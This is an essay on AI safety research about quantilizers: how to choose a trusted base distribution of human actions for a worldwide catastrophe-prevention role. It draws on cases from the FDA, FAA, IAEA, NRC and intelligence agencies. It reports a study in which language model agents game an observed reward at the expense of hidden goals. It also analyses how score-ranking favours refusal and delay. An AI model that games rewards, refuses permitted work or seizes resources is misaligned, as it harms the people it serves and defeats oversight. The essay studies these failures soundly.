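# Choosing a base distribution of human actions for a role no human has held

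## How a quantilizer works and the job it would be given

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that does somewhat better than people at a task without straying far from what they do. The agent starts from a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a competent person would take in the same position. It ranks those actions by a stated measure of success, keeps only the top-scoring fraction, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical, buildable design.

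The trusted distribution is called the base distribution, written γ. The design's safety guarantee limits how much worse than γ the agent can be, so the guarantee is only as good as γ. For many jobs the source of γ is obvious. A quantilizer that prescribes medicine, for example, would draw on what doctors prescribe. The catastrophe-prevention role, which is to detect and stop threats to civilisation worldwide, has no such source because no person or institution has ever held it. A quantilizer for that role would have to draw on actions from other roles. Plausible sources include safety regulators, intelligence agencies, United Nations peacekeepers and the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Officials imagined for the purpose and language models playing officials are also plausible sources, though they have less history behind them.

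### Why maximising an imperfect score is risky

The standard model of a rational agent is a maximiser, which compares every available action and takes the one with the highest expected score. That is fine if the score counts everything anyone cares about. Taylor's abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of a maximiser that trades on the stock market to make money, with no regard for whether its trades cause a crash. Its score measures profit correctly but has no term for crashes, so if the most profitable trade would cause one, the maximiser will make that trade.

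The general pattern is Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. The mildest is regression to the mean. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get a team that plays worse than its height suggests, since height and skill correlate imperfectly. The second is mistaken causation, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the third, other agents deliberately manipulate the measure. The fourth, which they call extremal Goodhart, matters most here. Strong selection pushes the choice into a region where the score and the real goal no longer move together. Weak selection may not reveal the problem because it never reaches that region.

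Language models already show a gap between the score and the goal, at least in simple tests. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned small grid puzzles into text and gave them to four models. In several of the puzzles, the reward the model can observe differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. In a puzzle about watering tomatoes, GPT-5-mini earned 13.26 points of observed reward and 3.41 of hidden reward. In another, where a supervisor is sometimes absent, it earned 28.09 observed and 13.39 hidden. They then trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. Observed reward rose, but hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell, so the gap widened.

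Some of that gap could exist because the models didn't know the purpose of each puzzle, which the prompts withheld. Çağatan and Zhao checked this on a boat-racing puzzle. Telling one model that its task was to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, but another model reached 48.42 with no hint. The puzzles are toys and stronger models have since come out, so we can infer little from these scores about how large the gap would be in a serious job. They do show that the gap appears even when nobody sets a trap for the model.

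One obvious response is to repair the score whenever a fault turns up. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and invented the now standard method of training language models on human feedback, thinks such repairs and better graders will help for the next few generations of models. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The quantilizer is meant for the faults nobody has found. It leaves the score unchanged and limits how hard the agent can optimize for it.

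### The procedure

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, a function U that scores each action, and a cut-off q between 0 and 1.

1. List the actions to which γ gives any probability.
2. Sort them by score, best first.
3. Go down the list, adding up their probabilities under γ, until the total reaches q. Drop everything below that point. If one action straddles the line, keep only the part of its probability that falls above it.
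4. Divide the remaining probabilities by q, so that they sum to 1 again, and draw one action at random.

Suppose an official learns that a private laboratory has ordered the ingredients for a dangerous pathogen. The numbers in the following table are invented. The γ column gives the probability of each response among officials of this kind, the score roughly measures how much risk the response removes, and the last three columns give the quantilizer's probability of choosing each response at three cut-offs.

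| Response | Score | γ | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid the site without a warrant and detain everyone | 9 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| Seize the shipment under a court order | 8 | 4% | 8% | 40% | 0 |
| Send inspectors | 5 | 14% | 28% | 40% | 0 |
| Write to the laboratory | 2 | 30% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| File the report and do nothing | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 1, the agent keeps the whole list and imitates the officials. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to the actions that γ contains.

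If the designers can sample from γ, they don't need to write it out in full. To approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the agent can draw a thousand actions, score them all and pick one at random from the best hundred. If the officials are unavailable, the samples might come from an imitation model, a learned model that predicts what they would do.

The sampling version closely resembles best-of-N, a common method with language models that draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N is open to gaming because the score may be accurate only on typical samples, and the top scorer among many is not typical. Even so, both methods provide protection by limiting how far the agent searches. Best-of-N can return an action only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times the action's probability under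 γ. Best-of-10 therefore multiplies the probability of any action by at most ten, which is also the ceiling for a quantilizer at q = 0.1.

### The cost bound and the harmful-share bound

No action in the table becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. This holds in general, and it follows directly from the procedure. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. An action wholly above the line gets exactly γ(a)/q. An action that straddles the line gets less than that, and an action below it gets zero. Therefore, for every action,

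Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this as a lemma. Both guarantees that matter here follow from it in a line or two.

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm it does that the score does not count. One natural way to measure it is by how much worse the action leaves the world than doing nothing would have, with a floor at zero. The expected hidden cost of the quantilizer is the sum of Q(a)·c(a) over all actions. Since c is never negative, replacing each Q(a) with the larger quantity γ(a)/q can only raise the sum:

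Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of drawing from γ itself, so a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. This limit is called the cost bound. In MIRI's description of Taylor's result, relying on a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of relying on γ, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The derivation doesn't depend on what c is, so the designers don't have to know which actions carry the hidden harm or what kind of harm it is.

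For the second guarantee, c(a) is 1 if action a is harmful and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of c is the probability of a harmful action. If a share h of the base distribution is harmful, at most h/q of the quantilizer's actions are. This is the harmful-share bound. If 2% of base actions are harmful, up to 20% of the quantilizer's actions can be harmful at q = 0.1, and all of them can be at q = 0.02.

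The raid in the table reaches both ceilings because it has the highest score of anything the officials do. The bound describes this worst case, but the actual harmful share after selection depends on where the harmful actions rank. If a fraction s of them lands above the cut-off, the share is h·s/q. Suppose 200 of 10,000 base actions are harmful and q = 0.1, so that 1,000 actions survive. If harm is unrelated to score, a tenth of the harmful actions survive, which is 20 of the 1,000, and the share stays at 2%. If half of them survive, the share is 10%. If they all score below the cut-off, it is zero.

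Demski and Garrabrant do the same calculation in reverse. They start from the amount of risk the designers can accept and divide the base distribution's expected error by it to get the cut-off, q. If the designers will accept 5% harmful actions and the base distribution contains 2%, q is 0.4, which is barely any selection. For q = 0.01 at the same tolerance, the base distribution could contain at most one harmful action in 2,000. To establish this from a record with 95% confidence, an investigator would need about 6,000 independent actions, none of them harmful, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. The investigator would also have to be able to recognise a harmful action in a record that the actor may have written.

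According to MIRI's summary, quantilization is optimal among strategies that are low-cost in this sense. Suppose a designer wants the cost bound to hold for every possible hidden cost, since the real one is unknown. Then no action's probability may exceed γ(a)/q, because a hidden cost that fell entirely on an action above that limit would break the bound. To get the highest expected score within the limit, a strategy must give the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. A similar-sounding rule, picking at random among actions whose score is within a few per cent of the maximum, has no such guarantee. Those actions could together have a probability of one in a million under γ, and the rule would multiply that by a million.

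The guarantee limits expected harm only relative to that of an ordinary action by the reference actor (the person, profession or institution whose actions supply γ). If such an action has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people, its expected toll is a thousand deaths, and at q = 0.01 the bound permits a hundred thousand. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. Taylor's paper lists long series of choices among the design's weak points, along with situations in which ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low value.

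The ceiling also applies to good actions. An action with zero probability under γ has zero probability under Q at every cut-off. A useful step that the reference actor takes once in 10,000 decisions has at most a 1% probability under Q when q = 0.01. So the base distribution needs coverage, meaning non-negligible probability on the actions that the job requires.

### What ranking removes and what it concentrates

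Most complaints about public institutions concern failures that a score can measure, such as ignoring a warning, sending a letter a year late or inspecting the wrong plant. If the score measures how much catastrophic risk an action removes, these actions rank low and the quantilizer discards them. Half of the officials in the example do nothing, and q = 0.5 is already low enough to exclude that choice. A reference actor can be slow, timid and often wrong and still make a good base distribution, as long as it does the right thing often enough to fill the top fraction q.

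Hidden harms behave differently, and the worrying ones are those that come with a high score. In the example, raiding a site without a warrant removes more risk than asking a judge first because it avoids the delay, and the score has no term for the rights of the people inside. Coercion and secrecy often work the same way, making an action more effective while harming someone else. Faking success can also raise the score. If the score relies on the actor's own reports, a fabricated report of foiling a plot scores as well as a true one, and better than an honest report of failing to stop one.

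The average quality of a reference actor is therefore a poor guide. An inspectorate that neglects half its cases but abuses nobody is a better source than a service that acts on every case but commits a grave abuse in one out of fifty. Most people would probably say the service was doing its job better.

It is worth subtracting from the score any harm that designers know how to measure, because that harm is then no longer hidden and ranking works against it. A penalty for warrantless raids, for example, would move the raid down the table. This leaves the harms that nobody thought of or could quantify. The quantilizer can handle some of these if the actor's record contains enough actions that are both effective and decent. The seizure and the inspection are such actions, and together they get 80% of the probability at q = 0.1. If the only way to score highly is to do hidden harm, the score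 is at fault and no cut-off will fix it, because a lax one gives a mediocre agent and a strict one gives a harmful agent.

### Where a trusted distribution comes from

Taylor suggests that γ could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The agent would then be a compromise between a human and a maximiser, because it would favour actions that score well but draw them from the things people do. MIRI's summary gives some examples. A maximiser asked to reduce cancer rates may raise the rate of some other fatal illness, so that people die before they develop cancer. Humans who work on cancer almost never try this, so γ gives it next to no probability and a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. A quantilizer is also unlikely to seize control of resources, which is useful for nearly any goal but which people in ordinary jobs do not do. Nor is it likely to hand the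 whole task to another machine that maximises without restraint, so long as γ gives that very low probability too.

In these cases the word "human" is easy to overlook because the relevant humans are easy to picture. They are doctors and medical researchers, thousands of whom have spent careers on the task with the powers it requires. MIRI concedes that the method depends strongly on how its designers specify γ. Demski and Garrabrant like the central idea, which they compare to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody has vouched for any single apple. But they ask more bluntly, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" and how anyone would estimate the expected error in such a distribution or settle on an acceptable level of risk. They also warn that adjusting the cut-off can seem to keep improving performance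 until a failure that may be sudden.

We can at least begin to answer this objection for a job that many people hold, by observing what they do and checking how often it goes wrong. But no one has held the catastrophe-prevention role, so the objection applies there in full. Seizing resources was supposed to count as bizarre under γ, but it may be routine for an actor whose job is to disarm people.

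### The job

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gives the fullest account of what the role would involve. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn holds at least one. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

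The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. States cannot watch and intercept their citizens reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that, among billions, there are always a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

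Bostrom's leading example is a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which he attributes to luck. Other vulnerabilities don't require fanatics. Two powers might each find that whichever strikes first survives. Millions of people might each gain a little from actions that together ruin everyone, as in a much worse version of global warming. An experiment might also carry a danger that the experimenters had miscalculated. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a thermonuclear test would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left one isotope of lithium out of their calculations.

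Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise the world against such things. The first is to restrict technological development. He thinks a general restriction is close to hopeless, since it would mean stopping inventive activity nearly everywhere, but he sees sense in holding back particular lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. The second is to change the distribution of human motives. He expects little from this, and guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%. The third and fourth are extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance, which he argues would together be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities.

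He defines preventive policing as a state's ability to stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, including people whom no punishment deters. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious footage goes to an officer who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. At about $140 per person per year, watching everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output. He also mentions jailing people pre-emptively on weak evidence, and thinks that after the loss of a few great cities the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

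Global governance, in his sense, is the ability to make states cooperate where they have strong incentives to refuse. Against a first-strike danger, a world authority would order every nuclear weapon dismantled and send inspectors with whatever intrusive powers they needed, or would keep an arsenal of its own to deter cheating. He notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everybody else would also suffice, and the means need not be fully legitimate. The warning before a catastrophe could be as short as hours or days, so these arrangements might have to be on standby beforehand.

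Bostrom does not recommend these measures or judge whether their benefits outweigh their harms. He warns that strong surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on everyone, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to replace it. For a quantilizer, these are close to a textbook case of hidden harm. The measures that could cause them would also remove the most catastrophic risk, so a score that counts only risk removed would rank those measures first.

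The hypothesis also explains why there is nobody to copy. In Bostrom's informal statement of it, survival takes "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented degrees" of policing or governance, so people have only ever done parts of the job. Its tasks are listed below.

| Task | Who has done a part of it | What the full job would add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoing technologies | Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants | A veto over whole lines of research, in every country |
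| Inspecting | Workplace and plant inspectors; international nuclear and chemical-weapons inspectors | Entry to any site, with or without the owner's or the state's agreement |
| Watching | Intelligence agencies | Cover of everyone who could do the damage, in real time |
| Intercepting | Police forces, coast guards, intelligence agencies | Near-perfect reliability, on very short notice |
| Separating rivals | United Nations peacekeepers | Power to hold back the strongest states |
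| Removing a hazard everywhere | The smallpox eradication campaign | Hazards that some people want to keep |

The first and last columns come from Bostrom's scenarios, and the middle one comes from general history. Imagined officials and language models have no row because they have done none of these things, although either could produce a plausible-sounding action for all six. The actors who do have a row behaved very differently from one another, but somebody could usually stop them. A company could take its regulator to court, and a government could refuse entry to an inspector or ask peacekeepers to leave. Any restraint on record came from people who knew they could be stopped, and the third column consists largely of powers that would keep others from stopping whoever held them.

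## Safety regulators and inspectors

Safety regulators are easier to stop than the other actors who have done part of this job. They act under published rules and have to give reasons, and anyone they refuse can usually appeal. They also write nearly everything down. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed one of its licensing rules in October 2026, it published the new text with an analysis of public comments and the telephone numbers of the officials responsible. The commission received 136 comments and clarified the rule in response, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

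An investigator who wants to know γ can sort such decisions by type and count them. The harmful share is harder to estimate, because most actors write their own records and leave out what embarrasses them. But outsiders such as judges, inspectors general and legislatures have often assessed regulators' work. A strict cut-off also requires thousands of similar decisions, and few institutions other than regulators have made that many.

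Appeals miss some harmful decisions, though, because only people who know that a decision hurt them will appeal, and these are mostly the applicants. A company that fails to get a licence knows what it lost, but people who would have benefited from its product may never have heard of it.

### Refusal and delay at the FDA

In 1960 Frances Kelsey joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as one of a handful of medical officers who reviewed new drugs. One of her first applications was for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in dozens of countries. According to the FDA, she refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was inadequate, despite constant pressure from the company. She held up the application by repeatedly pushing for more data, according to Global Health NOW, until late 1961, when it became clear that the drug caused severe birth defects and the company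 withdrew. Elsewhere, thalidomide deformed an estimated 10,000 or more children. Congress responded with a law, described in University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*, that required manufacturers to prove their drugs both safe and effective.

Kelsey was right, but a score that measures only the risk an action removes would have favoured the same decision for any drug, since a drug can't harm people if they can't buy it. Suppose that 60% of reviewers would approve an application, 30% would approve it with restrictions, 7% would ask for more data and 3% would refuse. A quantilizer using this score with q = 0.1 would refuse 30% of the time and ask for more data the other 70%. With q = 0.03, it would always refuse. The percentages are invented, but the score would rank the four options in the same order however good the drug was.

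A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. People harmed by an approved drug are visible and can sue and testify, but most of those who die because of a delay never learn that a treatment existed. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, a two-year delay results in 2,000 deaths, yet the record contains only requests for more data. Some economists estimate that delays to American medicines since 1962 have caused many more deaths than the extra caution prevented. Their estimates vary widely because each depends on guesses about which drugs would have arrived sooner and how many people would have taken them.

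Ranking therefore makes this failure more frequent, because delay is common in the record, scores well, and harms people who aren't in the file. The harmful-share bound doesn't protect against a harm this common.

Medicine is probably the easiest field in which to correct the score, because trials measure how much good a drug does and designers can subtract the deaths that a delay would cause. But the catastrophe-prevention role includes vetoes over whole lines of research, and there is no trial data on the benefits of discoveries not yet made. The proof that Kelsey was right also came from countries that had approved the drug, and a worldwide ban would have left no such countries for comparison.

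### Judgement handed to the manufacturer at the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an American aircraft design before the aircraft can enter service. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

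The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed account. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. That charge matters less for the figures that follow than for the report's conclusions, because most of the figures come from the Transportation Department's inspector general or from FAA and Boeing documents.

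American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to employees of the manufacturer. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The employees who did this work represented the FAA but were paid by Boeing, and 39% of those who answered a company survey that year said they had felt undue pressure. Four of the employees representing the FAA knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a result the pilot called catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that any of the four told the agency. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and within hours Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from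 the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

The committee called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Ignorance explains only part of what happened. FAA managers also overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a 2020 draft survey, 56% of the FAA's certification staff said that outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this affected safety.

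Handing a safety judgement to the firm that profits from it removes little risk, so in principle it ranks low and a quantilizer discards it. The more common this delegation is, the stricter the cut-off must be. MIRI's summary of quantilizers treats handing the whole task to another agent as something people very rarely do, but it is ordinary practice at the FAA. According to FAA data, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. If only 6% of base actions are the regulator's own judgements, any cut-off above 0.06 includes some delegation.

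A bigger worry is that the score depends on an estimate of how much risk an action removes, and in a captured agency that estimate comes from the companies that captured it. On paper the MAX complied with every rule. Boeing and the FAA each reviewed MCAS after the first crash, and each concluded that nobody had broken a regulation. A score based on official findings would have counted the certification of the MAX as a success, and ranking actions by that score would have kept it.

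The FAA produced one reasonably independent estimate. In December 2018 its analysts calculated that without a software fix the MAX could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. They generously assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. The agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix, and grounded it only after the second crash, later than China, the European Union and Canada did. Ranking would have helped here, because grounding the fleet removes far more risk than letting it fly, and other countries' regulators showed that grounding is something regulators do.

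A quantilizer would be right to ground the MAX, but the same ranking would lead it to ground every other aircraft too, nearly all of them wrongly. From 2010 to 2018, one passenger died on a US airline, in a country with more than ten million commercial flights a year. A score that doesn't count the benefits of travel gives no reason to allow any of those flights, and it would miss the deaths of people who drove instead. Closures therefore raise the same problem as refusals at the FDA.

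### Declared sites in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Iraq had been party to the treaty behind these inspections since 1969. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year and saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, all of which Iraq had declared. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later missions there, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these facilities took up not much more than a quarter of the site. A first-hand account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, describes how heavy escorts and earth banks 30 to 40 metres high kept inspectors from seeing the rest.

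Most of the clandestine work went on in a newer part of Tuwaitha where safeguards inspectors had never been, according to the chief inspector Dimitri Perricos, quoted by the Washington Institute. A British minister told Parliament that Britain had raised its concerns several times, and that the IAEA could request a special inspection if it had reason to believe that a state was diverting material (Hansard, 1991). In a later answer, the minister said that the agency's reports had not indicated any significant diversion (Hansard, 1991), which was accurate for the buildings the inspectors had seen.

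Ranking would filter these visits out, as long as the score doesn't count a clean report as a success, because a tour of a declared laboratory that finds nothing removes hardly any risk. But filtering helps only if γ contains better actions. If no inspector ever entered the new part of the site, no cut-off can select that action. A quantilizer built on the IAEA's inspections in the 1980s would have chosen the most thorough visits to the wrong buildings. This record lacks coverage, but it would look attractive to anyone who considered only the share of harmful actions, because it contains almost nothing abusive.

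Later years are better in this respect because the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access and requires states to provide more information. The agency argues that if it had had this authority in 1991, Iraq could not have hidden most of its clandestine work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. The protocol applies only to states that accept it.

### Which years to copy

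Whereas the IAEA changed after a failure, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is changing because a president thought it too cautious. Its case shows how much a base distribution can depend on the period sampled. In May 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but has authorised only a fraction of that number since, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. The order accuses the commission of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks with too little regard for the downsides of such caution, and notes that other energy sources also do harm, for instance through pollution.

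This complaint is about hidden cost in the sense that matters for a quantilizer. Refusing a reactor scores well because an unbuilt reactor can't melt down, and licensing files don't record the deaths from smoke from the coal burned instead. The general point doesn't depend on the comparison of reactor counts, which is weaker evidence than it looks because construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also kept American utilities from ordering plants after the 1970s.

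The order gave the commission 18 months to decide on any new reactor and a year to decide whether to let an existing one keep running. It also told the commission to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation does some harm, to cut its safety advisory committee to the legal minimum, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported that the commission proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor licensing rules in July 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* counted eight proposals with comment periods in July and August.

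Some changes are now final. Hearings where the public can contest a licence often took years, but most should take about one year under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The commission has also moved to end the safety committee's mandatory review of licence renewals. The investment writer Gayed counts 85 affected renewals in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026).

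Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, believes Trump's orders "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the commission, partly because it must now submit changes in regulation to the White House. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected this and said that it would take longer than 18 months to review a reactor if safety required it. It is too early to tell who is right, because the commission has made so few decisions under the new rules.

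A designer who wanted to copy the commission would have to choose between these periods, and how much the choice matters depends on the quantilizer's cut-off. Suppose, using invented figures, that refusals and open-ended delays made up 30% of decisions in the cautious years and make up 3% under the new rules. Since these actions score highest, their share of the quantilizer's choices would be as follows.

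| Years copied | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious period | 30% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| New rules | 3% | 6% | 30% | 100% |

With mild selection, the quantilizer follows the policy of whichever government was in power. Strong selection for risk removed undoes the reform, because even a permissive regulator sometimes refuses, and those refusals rank high. Safety reviews that the new commission skips or hurries rank low and are filtered out. The ranking therefore pushes both periods towards the caution that Trump objected to. If the designers think that caution was excessive, they have to include its drawbacks in the score, since sampling different years will not be enough.

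### Parties that never asked for permission

Regulators have power over the FDA's applicants, Boeing and the owners of reactors mostly because these firms need their approval. When a licensing agency does nothing, the drug stays off the market and the reactor stays unbuilt. In the catastrophe-prevention role, doing nothing lets the dangerous activity continue. In the earlier example of a laboratory with the ingredients for a pathogen, filing the report and doing nothing let the laboratory carry on. Requesting more data is among the strongest actions in the FDA's record, but it would have no effect on a group that never intended to apply for a licence.

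Regulators pursue people who evade them, and they seize counterfeit medicines, for example, but they rely on courts and police in a country where the offender can be found. They can be lenient even with a firm that accepts their authority. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. It settled them for $12 million and the threat of $24 million more. The House committee compared these sums with Boeing's gross profits of over $80 billion in the years when most of the violations occurred.

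The inspections of Iraq after the Gulf War come closest to what the role would require. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council authorised the IAEA to inspect any known or suspected nuclear site there and to destroy or remove whatever could serve a weapons programme. Iraq formally accepted the inspections but obstructed them. In June, guards turned inspectors away from a military camp, and when the inspectors got in three days later, the equipment they were looking for was gone. The team gave no notice of its next attempt. While guards at another camp argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with machinery for enriching uranium. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

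In July, as pressure for tougher sanctions grew, Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. In September another team seized documents about bomb design, and the Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for days because they would not give the papers back. Thorne describes one document as a progress report on key areas of weapons development.

These are the actions a quantilizer needs near the top of its list, because they removed a lot of risk and did little harm. Unfortunately, they are rare. Thorne's chronology has eight missions in 1991, all in one country. If one in a thousand of the agency's inspections is such a mission, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose one at most 10% of the time.

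The inspectors also depended on other people's force for access. They went in after Iraq's military defeat, with the Security Council behind them, and Iraq still turned them away at the gates. The work was much easier in South Africa, where the government cooperated. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), South Africa had secretly built seven nuclear devices and dismantled them by 1991. It disclosed the programme in 1993 and invited the IAEA to every site. A quantilizer that copied these inspectors could search a building with the owner's permission, but would wait outside if the owner refused. To give it a way past a refusal, its designers would have to look to actors who use coercion or work in secret.

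## Intelligence agencies

When people refuse to cooperate, intelligence agencies can still read their messages, recruit insiders and work under false names. They also act before anyone has committed a crime. A base distribution drawn from their record would therefore give meaningful probability to steps that regulators never take. In the example of the laboratory with the pathogen ingredients, an agency might pay a technician for information or secretly replace the shipment with something harmless.

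Sometimes this works as the catastrophe-prevention role would need it to. In October 2003 American and British intelligence tracked uranium centrifuge parts from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network to a ship bound for Libya. The ship's German owner agreed to divert it to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts. Two months later Libya announced it would give up its weapons programmes. The inspectors who toured Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s had no way to do anything similar.

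The agencies also make enough decisions to sample from. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. A special court approves the procedures once a year, and the agencies then choose targets without a separate court order for each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. Even at q = 0.01, about 3,500 of those choices would remain. According to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection (Michigan Public, 2026).

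### How well the methods work

Intelligence agencies' actions are hard to score because success usually means that nothing happened, and the people best placed to report a foiled plot often want credit for foiling it. The best check on their accounts comes from official inquiries whose staff could read the secret files.

In one such inquiry, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined a programme under which the National Security Agency (NSA) had for years collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk and searched them for links to terrorists. The board is an independent body that is meant to ensure the government balances counterterrorism against privacy and civil liberties, as its chairman told Congress (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). It found "no instance" in which the programme had directly contributed to the discovery of an unknown plot, according to Free Government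 Information, which also lists dissents by two members. A narrower programme replaced it in 2015 and did little better. By the board's count, the FBI got unique information from two of the 15 reports that drew on the new programme up to 2019, and only one significant investigation followed (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*).

A quantilizer that scored actions using the board's counts would discard this sort of bulk collection, because it removes very little risk. But it took an outside inquiry to produce those counts, years after the NSA had started collecting. A quantilizer has to score an action before taking it, and at that point the only estimate available may be the agency's own.

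Those estimates can be badly wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The agencies' case on biological weapons relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, so the errors seem to have been honest.

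Selecting the top-scoring actions makes honest errors worse. If an agency overestimates some threats and underestimates others, the actions that score highest will tend to be the ones against threats it has overestimated. This is another case of regression to the mean.

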